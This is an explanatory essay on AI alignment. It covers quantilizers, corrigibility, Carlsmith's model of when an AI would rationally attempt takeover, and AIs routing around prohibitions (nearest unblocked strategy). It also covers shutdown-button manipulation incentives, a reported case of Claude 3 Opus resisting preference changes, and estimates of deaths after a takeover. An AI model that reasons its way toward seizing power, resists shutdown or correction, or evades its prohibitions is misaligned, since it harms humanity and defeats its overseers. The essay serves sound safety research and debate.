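The bound on expected harm doesn't depend on the AI's goal. Even if an enemy had written the goal, the quantilizer at the junction would have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a crash each time. By that standard, every goal is acceptable, and constraints on the goal affect the AI's usefulness more than its safety.

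A quantilizer's drawback is that it can't reliably do things that are very rare in its base distribution. Suppose a human would come up with a plan to cure some disease one time in a billion. To choose that plan reliably, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion. If a human would also take a disastrous action one time in a million, the bound would offer no protection. Quantilizers work well only when disastrous actions are much rarer than the actions we want from them.

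Small risks also add up. A one-in-10,000 chance of a crash becomes a 63% chance of at least one crash over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with about 1% for the base distribution. Companies that want more impressive results would be tempted to choose a smaller q. The bound also applies only to a system that chooses in this way, so developers who train a system to be a quantilizer would have to make sure that it had not learned to maximise its goal instead.

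## Must an AI share human values, or only refuse to seize power?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that nobody needs to build an AI that pursues its own long-term goals unchecked. If he is right, value fragility matters less. He accepts that current training methods probably won't get such goals exactly right. But if developers can build AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power, many goals that would be disastrous in an unchecked AI become acceptable.

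Yudkowsky uses "sovereign AI" to mean an AI that wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection. People could safely let it run the future, even if it ignored anyone who tried to stop it. A corrigible AI has imperfect goals but accepts instruction, correction and shutdown. Ideally it also doesn't deceive its developers, keeps its off switch working, and makes sure any AI it builds is corrigible too.

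Writers sometimes use "corrigible" more loosely, for any powerful AI that doesn't kill everyone despite having imperfect values. Carlsmith distinguishes this from corrigibility in the strict sense. Most people would fight anyone who tried to kill or brainwash them, so they aren't strictly corrigible, but they aren't trying to wipe out humanity either. His own standard is that an AI shouldn't "go rogue", which means seeking power in ways its developers didn't intend. The AI has to meet this standard only in the situations it will really face.

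Corrigibility also looks like the easier target on formal grounds. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* presents a theorem suggesting that aligning an AI with all human values is intractable, mainly because there are so many of them. By that measure, a few rules about shutdown and honesty should be easier to instil, although even a short list can contain very difficult items.

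### What would make takeover worth trying?

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when an attempt to take over would be rational from an AI's point of view. In a later version, Carlsmith describes four features of the AI's motives that matter:

- Satisfaction is how good the AI considers its best permitted option.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
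- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances, her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion is mostly fear of getting caught. The company can make theft less likely by paying her more or by hiring someone more honest. It can also improve its security, which lowers her chance of success without changing her motives.

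The four factors apply only to an AI that plans and cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hijacking extra computers, but it probably wouldn't have time.

A simple inequality combines the factors. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S the value it places on success, F the value it places on failure, I the strength of its inhibition, and C the value it places on complying. It attempts a takeover if:

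pS + (1 − p)F − I > C

As long as the AI prefers success to failure, this is the same as:

p > (C + I − F) / (S − F)

If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the AI has no inhibition, it tries to seize power whenever its chance of success, p, is greater than the value it places on compliance, C. It therefore needs a better than 60% chance if C is 0.6, and a better than 95% chance if C is 0.95. The table shows how the other factors change this threshold.

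| Assumptions | Chance of success needed if compliance is worth 0.6 | Chance of success needed if compliance is worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Success worth 1, failure worth 0, no inhibition | 60% | 95% |
| The same, but failure worth −1 | 80% | 97.5% |
| The same as the first row, but inhibition of 0.2 | 80% | It never tries |
| The same as the first row, but success worth only 0.7 | 86% | It never tries |

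The last row could describe an AI that needs help from many other AIs with different values and would have to share power with them afterwards.

Fear of failure can raise the chance of success an AI requires before it attempts a takeover, but never to 100%, because failure matters less as success becomes more certain. Inhibition counts against a takeover even when success is guaranteed, so an AI never attempts one if the value of compliance plus the strength of its inhibition is at least the value of success.

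### Partly shared values matter most in the middle

Suppose a partial constraint makes an AI's values more like ours, so that it thinks better of a world run by humans. Without the constraint, the value it places on compliance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With it, the range is 0.5 to 1. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and there is no inhibition, the constraint has these effects:

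| AI's chance of success | Chance that it tries without the constraint | Chance that it tries with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

The ranges are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. A weak AI seldom has a reason to try to seize power, whatever its values, while an AI that is almost sure to succeed has a reason to try unless it is almost perfectly content. The constraint makes the most difference for AIs between these extremes. The acceptable region therefore shrinks as AI systems become more powerful, even if their goals stay the same.

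Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI catastrophe relies heavily on an extreme case where a superintelligence can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI doesn't need to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that doesn't trigger its inhibitions, so even a tiny amount of ambition would be enough to motivate a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* recounts Bostrom's example of an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip. The AI makes the paperclip, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it did.

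In a comment on the same essay, Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, says that the usual argument "proves too much". He doesn't fully share the values of almost anyone else on Earth, yet nobody has violently disempowered him. Given the inequality, this isn't surprising, because conquest usually fails or brings heavy losses, and most people have quite good lives without it. Barnett's point is a strong argument against the idea that any difference in values leads to war. It is less reassuring about an AI that could win easily, since human groups with an overwhelming military advantage have often used it.

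How soon an AI will have such an advantage is uncertain. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have one if progress is very fast. But by the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have been improving computer security and monitoring, and rival companies would have powerful AIs of their own. These other AIs would make it harder for a single system to take over, though they might also join in.

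### Three different questions about fragility

In 2024 Carlsmith pointed out that value fragility has different implications for what an AI does after a takeover, whether it attempts one when success is easy, and whether it attempts one when success is hard.

Fragility matters most directly after a takeover, when an AI with slightly wrong values could optimise very hard with nobody to stop it.

When takeover is easy, the fragility of value hardly affects whether an AI tries to take over. Even an AI that expects a human-run world to give it 99% of what it wants might take over to get the last 1%.

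When takeover is hard, whether an AI attempts it depends on how the AI regards human values. If people went on to optimise the universe for exactly what they valued, an AI with slightly different values might find the result as worthless as people would find a universe of paperclips, so it would have little to lose by attempting takeover. In the toy model, an AI that values compliance at only 0.05 attempts takeover once its chance of success exceeds 5%.

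A human-run future could be more attractive to an AI than this if people never optimise the universe so hard, if the AI cares mostly about the near future, or if it needs few resources to get nearly everything it wants. People could also make credible promises to share power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs some of the unintended things they want, if these take few resources to provide and the AI hasn't behaved dangerously. For instance, if an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers can easily give it one. The proposal isn't presented as one that will work indefinitely as AIs become vastly more powerful. In the toy model, raising the value of compliance to 0.99 doesn't deter an AI that has a 99.9% chance of successfully seizing power.

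### Would an AI with perfect values take over?

Even an AI with perfect long-term values might take over. People make mistakes and fight each other, so an AI that wanted exactly the right future would probably expect to do better by running things itself. It would presumably take over gently, and perhaps even legally. It would have no need to take over if people would reach the same future with its help, but Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely if taking over is easy for the AI.

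An AI's values might keep it from seizing power if they include a strong objection to takeover itself, for example because it cares about fairness, legitimacy and pluralism. But that objection has the same effect as a refusal to seize power. Without it, an AI could share all of our hopes for the distant future and still take control from us. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would leave us in charge if it always refused to seize power.

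Whether a benevolent takeover is acceptable depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith wants to avoid such a takeover and doesn't think a perfectly benevolent AI dictator is clearly the ideal outcome. Barnett is much less worried about AIs that gain most of the world's wealth by lawful competition, and thinks their civilisation could be at least as rich as ours.

### One open-ended drive

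Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better target for now than sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning the AI can always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy, and that one such preference makes the whole mix open-ended. If an AI had 20 preferences, each with an independent 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be about 88%.

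Carlsmith replies that an AI may not have so many drives. It could care only about some odd version of reward. He also argues that an AI can have a reason to take over and still decide against it. If an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and compliance at 0.99, one open-ended drive may account for the whole 0.01 gap, but an inhibition against takeover worth 0.02 would outweigh it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that takeover has no downside for the AI.

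This reply seems right about how an AI would weigh its drives. But it requires the inhibition to apply to every workable route to power, and the AI to see little difference in value between a future it controls and one it doesn't. An AI that cares about what happens in distant galaxies could see an enormous difference.

Carlsmith is more concerned that developers will make AIs ambitious on purpose, because customers want systems that can pursue real-world results for years. He notes that even these customers have little use for an AI that tries to optimise the whole future of the universe. Some work, such as checking code for suspicious behaviour, requires no long-term goals. An AI might also pursue profits for ten years only to follow its instructions, without caring about the profits themselves. But he concedes that some AIs will need to be ambitious enough to have a reason to seize power,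 so their inhibitions will have to be strong.

### Getting round a prohibition

The other main objection is that a capable AI will find a way around any list of forbidden actions. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if developers add a penalty that rules out the action an AI considers best, its next-best action will often be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, if developers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to give them heroin, it may look for a different drug with much the same effect.

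According to Arbital, we should expect this when the AI searches for anything that achieves its goal, the possible actions are too varied to list, and the developers can't directly specify everything they care about. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because there are only nine squares and anyone can check them all. An AI that must not play in the centre square can't find another square that is almost the centre. Companies meet these conditions better. After a government bans a profitable practice, they often switch to something very similar that is just within the law. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to stop its strategy, it found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

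The more routes to takeover an AI has, the less likely its inhibitions are to block them all. Suppose each route has a 90% chance of triggering an inhibition strong enough to stop the AI. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them are blocked is about 35% with ten routes and about 0.003% with 100. But the routes may not be independent. An AI that objects only to lying and hacking can look for a route that involves neither, whereas an AI that objects to taking power from people without their consent has a reason to reject every route.

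Arbital recommends having the AI choose only from strategies that people have approved, instead of from everything they haven't forbidden. This is safer but limits the AI to what its overseers have anticipated. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI could learn the general rule behind specific prohibitions without learning to manipulate the people who supply them. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about weaker AIs, because if an AI could take over only by hacking data centres or lying to people, penalising those two things in training might be enough to prevent it, even if the training was imprecise.

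### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith argues that refusing to do certain things may not require very precise values. He gives the example of a slightly wrong concept of a cat, which is usually good enough for recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. Creating the most cat-like image possible would push that concept to its limit, where small errors can have large effects. An honest person uses honesty as a filter, ruling out dishonest actions and then choosing among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

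He then imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations that actually come up. People's concepts of honesty also differ in strange hypothetical cases, but we don't usually conclude from this that other people will lie when it matters.

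Even if the second AI did search for the most schmonest action possible, it might choose something bizarre that wasn't an attempt to gain power. Maximising a long-term outcome gives an AI a reason to want more resources, but choosing the action that best fits some description generally doesn't. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no similar argument that slightly wrong versions of corrigibility lead to takeover.

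The comparison with photographs has a weakness, though, because ordinary photographs aren't chosen to exploit the classifier's errors, and an AI's plans may be. If an AI has a long-term goal and uses schmonesty only to filter its plans, its search will tend to find useful plans that schmonesty allows but honesty would forbid. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that small errors are a problem in this case. He is more optimistic if the AI pursues the long-term goal only because it wants to follow instructions. If its concept of following instructions breaks down in a strange situation, its pursuit of the goal may break down too, which would make it less useful but not necessarily dangerous.

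Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a capable AI will be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to their book, they call corrigibility "anti-natural". They argue that solving hard problems means finding unexpected ways past obstacles, and that a developer's safeguards are obstacles too. They expect training to produce imitations of corrigibility that look good in tests but fail as the AI becomes more capable.

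### The shutdown button

Another supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, explains why corrigibility is difficult to achieve even in a very simple model. In it, an AI has two utility functions, U1 for following the user's instructions and U2 for shutting down cleanly. Pressing a button is supposed to switch the AI from U1 to U2. But while the AI is maximising U1, it expects to score worse on U1 if anyone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent the press.

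A natural solution, a single function that equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does, gives the AI a reason to influence whether the user presses it. If the AI expects 0.7 from following instructions and 0.9 from shutting down, it benefits from frightening the user into pressing the button. If the numbers are reversed, it benefits from keeping the user away from the button.

Developers could rescale the functions so that the AI expects 0.8 either way, but this works only until something changes. If a setback lowers the expected value of following instructions to 0.5, shutdown again has the higher expected value, and the AI will pursue it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that mathematicians at several workshops, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, failed to find a really good solution. They suspect that the real world will only add complications.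 They also say that researchers had predicted for years that an AI would resist changes to its preferences, as Claude 3 Opus did in a 2024 experiment.

Carlsmith thinks this line of research has focused too much on agents that always maximise one consistent utility function. He would prefer an AI to judge actions by whether they follow its instructions now, even if they lead to its shutdown and so stop it from following instructions later. Such an AI has no reason to manipulate the shutdown button, because it doesn't compare the future in which someone presses it with the future in which no one does. This avoids the paradox, but developers still have to train an AI to reason this way, even on long, difficult tasks. A commenter on his essay expects ordinary training to fail at this, because an AI working hard to finish a task would treat an order to stop as an obstacle.

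The alignment researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, instead of a restriction on some other goal such as improving the world. The AI would then have no competing goal that gave it a reason to resist correction. When he described the idea in a podcast interview in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested it.

### How strong should the inhibition be?

An AI will override an inhibition that is too weak when the stakes are high, but an absolute inhibition causes other problems. Almost any action has some tiny chance of misleading someone, so an AI with an absolute rule against deception might spend all its effort reducing that chance and never do anything useful. An AI with several absolute rules would also be stuck if every option broke one of them. Carlsmith's best guess is that inhibitions should have a large but finite weight. An explicit ban on attacking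 had something like this effect in the replays of Mythos 5's hacking exercise, where it stopped most of the attacks but not all.

Developers also can't safely test the case that matters most, which is how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to seize power. They can only observe it when it has no such chance. A schemer would behave well until then, and even a sincere AI could act differently once it had the chance. Carlsmith thinks the difference between the two situations could be small if developers avoid making an AI more capable just as it gains new opportunities.

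He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he says relying on AIs with alien motives to refuse power would be "an extremely scary situation". He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as reliably as current ones do, and will help researchers find a better way to control the motives of superintelligent systems before anyone builds them.

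## Would an AI with partly humanlike goals spare people after a takeover?

If an AI seizes power in spite of its inhibitions, what happens to people depends on what else it wants. Whether the result is a catastrophe depends on which of three standards we use:

- Extinction: everyone dies.
- Permanent loss of control: people can never again decide their own future, even if they live comfortably.
- Loss of most of the future's value: the future is far worse than it could have been, whoever runs it.

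Nobody can reverse a takeover, so every goal that leads to one is unacceptable by the second standard. The other two can come apart.

| What the AI does after taking over | Does humanity survive? | Does most of the future's value survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns everything into paperclips | No | No |
| Keeps people in a comfortable reserve and turns everything else into paperclips | Yes | No |
| Runs the universe as people would want on reflection | Yes | Yes |
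| Replaces people with very different minds that flourish | No | Disputed |

A partial constraint that moves an AI from the first row to the second prevents extinction but barely changes the value of the future. Preventing extinction this way matters enormously to someone who mostly wants their children to grow up, but very little to someone who mostly cares about what happens in billions of galaxies.

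### The price of sparing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares explains why an AI that was totally indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. Even if the AI left them alone, Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light. People who have built one superintelligence might also build a second, which could become a serious rival.

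Christiano replied in a comment that total indifference is possible but not very likely, because an AI would give up so little by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year, which hardly matters if it can go on using other galaxies for billions of years.

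A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per person. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of them don't believe in. On Christiano's figures, an AI would refuse to use such a small share of its resources to spare people only if it cared about them less than humanity cares about almost anything.

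Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The AI could move people into shelters while its factories wrecked the surface, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Leaving Earth intact would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would use the least, perhaps a trillionth, but many people would regard that as death.

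### When a little care isn't enough

Only a patient AI would lose little from a month's delay. If an AI values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.4% of the total value by waiting a month, which is more than four million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

Competition between AIs could also give them more reason not to spare people. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason people would die out after a takeover. If sparing people delayed an AI by a few days, that could decide which AI wins, even though the delay wouldn't matter to the AIs as a group.

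A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a more basic objection, that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

The difference is easy to see in a formula. Suppose an AI has R units of resources and spends h of them on people. One possible AI maximises

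log(R − h) + w × log(h)

where w is the weight it gives to people. Its best choice is h = wR / (1 + w). If w is one millionth, it spends about a millionth of everything it has on people, a thousand times what Greenblatt thinks their survival would cost. Another possible AI maximises

R − h + v

where v is a fixed bonus that it gets only if people survive. This AI spares people only if v is greater than the cost. If the cost is one galaxy out of a billion, it has to value humanity more than a hundred billion stars. It might even plan to spare people and then change its mind on learning that the universe is larger than it thought, because the cost grows with R while v stays the same.

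Greenblatt replied that he means the first kind of care. He finds it fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that humans often care in this way but doubted that AIs trained with reinforcement learning would. A constraint that gives an AI humanlike goals therefore does much more to prevent extinction if the AI also learns to weigh them in this human way.

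### What counts as caring?

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, and to keep caring as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They write that an AI that gave all human values a little weight might leave people a small but pleasant corner of the universe. If it had only some of those values, such as something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, it might instead preserve a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes, much as people who love nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children.

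Even an AI that cares about "free people getting what they want" could satisfy this preference in awful ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. It might also copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave the people there alone, so that whoever first learns to control the simulation becomes a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and expect an AI not to care about people even in these ways.

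Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes checking with the people we are trying to help, and trying something else if they hate what we are doing. He thinks an AI wouldn't need a very precise form of care to avoid treating people in ways they consider as bad as murder. Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view during their exchange. He accepted that a random superintelligence might keep people around and warp them, though he thought the argument supported only the claim that the chance of this is at least 1 in 1,000.

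Most of the supplement's examples are bad futures with living people in them. They are good evidence that a little care won't preserve most of the future's value, but much weaker evidence that it won't prevent extinction. Christiano's argument shows at most that keeping people alive would take few resources, and those people could still live miserable or very confined lives.

### How many people would die?

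In 2025, Greenblatt considered three causes of death in a takeover by misaligned AIs. His best guess was that such a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes Earth uninhabitable | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | An 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
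| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about an 85% chance that this motive would be enough to save most people from industrial growth. Multiplying the two gives 72%, which leaves a 28% risk. He lowered the risk to about 25% because some AIs might not want to grow so fast.

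By Greenblatt's figures, a partial constraint that guaranteed a small motive to keep people alive would lower the 28% to 15%. It would do little about the other two causes, because a small motive won't stop an AI from killing people when doing so makes a takeover more likely to succeed. Preventing that would take a much stronger motive, to which he gave perhaps a 30% chance.

Much of his optimism rests on trade rather than on the AI's own values. He thinks other beings who care about humans might offer the AI something in return for sparing them. These beings could be aliens that the AI meets later, or distant civilisations that it never meets but trades with acausally, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do. In a later comment, he put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide a sufficient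 reason at about 75%, provided that the AI is interested in such trades and nobody offers more for something else.

If we dismiss trade with aliens and use the same figures, the chance that people survive industrial growth is about 35% × 85%, or 30%, so the risk is 70%. A constraint that guaranteed a little care would cut that risk to 15%. Humanlike goals are therefore much more valuable if no aliens would trade for our survival.

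These estimates are very rough, and Greenblatt has changed his several times. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third and later to about 20%. After the 2025 post, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. Part of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

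Others expect far more deaths. John Clark Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, because he thinks it is unlikely to kill only some of them. People would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so the AI would have to either exterminate them or lose. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Christiano estimates a roughly 50% chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths.

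### Near misses

A paperclip maximiser has no reason to create anyone who could suffer, unless this helps it make paperclips. But an AI that cares about minds may create a great many of them, and if it is slightly wrong about what is good for them, the result could be worse than extinction. Brian Tomasik calls such a goal a "near miss" in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering.

Tomasik's simplest example is an AI that has a perfect description of human values but minimises them instead of maximising them because of an error in one sign. A more accurate description would make the outcome worse. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, but similar mistakes do happen. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether an email about the chairman's account was genuine. A member of the IT staff meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got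 into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong, so it creates beings with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Each would suffer much less than the victims of an AI that was trying to cause suffering, but there could be an astronomical number of them.

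Even a very small chance of a sign error, which would make an AI maximize suffering instead of minimizing it, could outweigh the benefits of teaching the AI to care about suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the greatest possible amount of suffering. An AI that works as intended would prevent all of that millionth, while one with a sign error would produce the maximum. If the chance of a sign error is greater than one in a million, teaching the AI to care about suffering increases suffering on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether the conclusion is right.

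He compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue as zero when the tax rate is 0% or 100% and highest somewhere in between. There is almost no risk of a near miss if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and none if developers succeed perfectly. The risk peaks at some unknown point in between. A partial constraint that brings an AI's goals closer to ours could therefore move it towards the peak or past it.

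This curve covers only one source of suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. A paperclip maximiser might simulate animals or people in agony if the results were useful, and nothing in its goal would count against doing so. An AI with partly human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of torture. It might also misunderstand consciousness and create very few minds that can feel anything. Tomasik accepts all of this and doesn't think it is obvious that near misses cause more suffering overall.

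### Less extinction, more suffering

A constraint on an AI's goals rules out some goals and leaves others possible. If the remaining goals lead to extinction less often than the ones ruled out, but to severe suffering more often, the constraint makes extinction less likely and severe suffering more likely.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of AIs that take over have alien goals, with an 80% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of causing severe suffering on a vast scale. The other 10% have humanlike goals, with a 25% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of causing severe suffering. Ruling out all the alien goals lowers the chance of extinction from 74.5% to 25% but raises the chance of severe suffering from 1.4% to 5%. Because the fall is about 14 times as large as the rise, ruling out alien goals makes things worse overall only if severe suffering is more than about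 14 times as bad as extinction, assuming that the two outcomes don't overlap and all other futures are equally good. People disagree a great deal about how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that the two kinds of risk are comparable in both severity and probability.

Humanlike goals could lead to more suffering. An AI with such goals is more likely to want minds to exist, and it could then make mistakes about their welfare. It might also acquire human cruelty along with kindness. A commenter in the debate over small kindness asked why an AI that used a trillionth of its resources to give weaker beings what they want wouldn't use another trillionth to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in people, because it gains an AI nothing in training. That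 argument is reasonable for ordinary training but less convincing if developers train AIs to compete with each other, since threats and revenge could help an AI win.

The trade-off also depends on which human values an AI picks up. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AIs might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing people alone but wouldn't want to create new ones, so it could prevent extinction without much risk of filling the universe with misery. Although its goal sounds kinder, an AI that wanted as many happy minds as possible would be a much bigger gamble.

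## How does a partial constraint enter a numerical risk estimate?

Many numerical estimates of AI risk multiply several probabilities, and a limit on an AI's goals changes only some of them. For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies six probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be) by 2070. Each factor is the probability that a claim is true, assuming all the earlier claims are true.

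| Claim | Probability | Would a limit on AI goals change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build powerful AI agents that make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | No |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Hardly |
| 3. Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
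| 4. Some deployed agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Perhaps |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Yes, for some definitions of catastrophe |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers to put very little confidence in these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the factors, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

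Carlsmith has since raised the 5% figure. He changed it to more than 10% in May 2022, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future. The first two factors also look close to certain now that companies sell AI agents that can do advanced mathematics and programming. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four unchanged gives about 10%. But the structure of the 2021 estimate is still useful for working out how a constraint affects the risk.

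### Which factors change?

If a constraint on AI goals halves the third factor, from 40% to 20%, the total also halves, from 5.1% to about 2.6%. For someone who is only 30% confident that the constraint holds, the estimate is a weighted average of the two totals, 0.3 × 2.6% + 0.7 × 5.1%, or about 4.4%.

More generally, if c is the credence that a constraint holds and d is the share of the risk it would remove, then:

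new risk = old risk × (1 − c × d)

Here c is 0.3 and d is 0.5, so the risk falls by 15%. With the same credence, even a constraint that removed all of the risk would leave a risk of 3.6%. Being certain that the moderate constraint holds would lower the estimate more than having a perfect constraint that is only 30% likely to hold.

Halving the third factor is a generous assumption, because the constraint affects only the system's objectives, and in Carlsmith's account, whether a system seeks power in practice also depends on its capabilities and circumstances.

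Carlsmith discusses limits on goals mostly under the sixth factor, where he considers whether intelligent systems might converge on similar goals, which could make a future run by AI less bad. He notes that Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis allows such convergence, but he doubts that systems would converge on certain goals on the grounds that those goals are objectively right. For example, an AI programmed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

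If AI systems converged on acceptable goals, the effect would probably show up before any takeover, in the third and fourth factors. The next table uses changes of invented sizes to show what happens when one constraint affects several factors at once.

| What the constraint changes | Risk if it certainly holds | Risk with 30% credence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Factor 3 falls from 40% to 20% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
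| Factor 4 also falls, from 65% to 45% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Factor 6 also falls, from 95% to 50% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

The last row could describe an AI that cares enough about people to keep them alive after it takes over. The row makes sense only if a takeover that people survive doesn't count as a catastrophe. Someone who counts any permanent loss of control as a catastrophe should leave the sixth factor unchanged, and someone who counts only deaths should probably give it a starting value well below 95%.

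Doubt about whether the constraint holds matters more here than the constraint's exact effects. Going from the second row to the fourth lowers the remaining risk by almost two-thirds if the constraint is certain to hold, but by only about a tenth if we think it has a 30% chance of holding.

A constraint can also raise a factor. Carlsmith's estimates for the fourth and fifth factors are lower partly because he expects warning shots, smaller failures that people notice and respond to. If a constraint removed the most blatantly bad goals but left subtler ones, there might be fewer warning shots. If the third factor halved but the fifth rose from 40% to 60%, the total would be 3.9%, and about half of the benefit would be lost.

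### Has the estimate already counted the constraint?

All these calculations assume that the original estimate made no allowance for the constraint, which is often false. One of Carlsmith's reasons for putting the third factor at only 40% is that penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. Someone who halves his 40% because training removes badly behaved goals is counting the same reason twice.

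Suppose the 5.1% estimate already included a 30% chance that some constraint holds and halves the risk. The risk would then be about 3.0% if the constraint holds and 6.0% if it doesn't, because those figures, weighted at 30% and 70%, average to 5.1%. Hearing about the constraint would be no reason to change the estimate, but proof that it holds would lower the estimate to 3.0%, and proof that it fails would raise it to 6.0%.

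In 2023 the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued that a fully rational AI would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He thought the orthogonality thesis was about 50% likely to be true, and still gave AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

Those two numbers are consistent. If there is no risk when the thesis is false, an overall estimate of 8% implies a 16% risk when it is true. Halving the 8% because the thesis might be false would count Adelstein's doubts twice.

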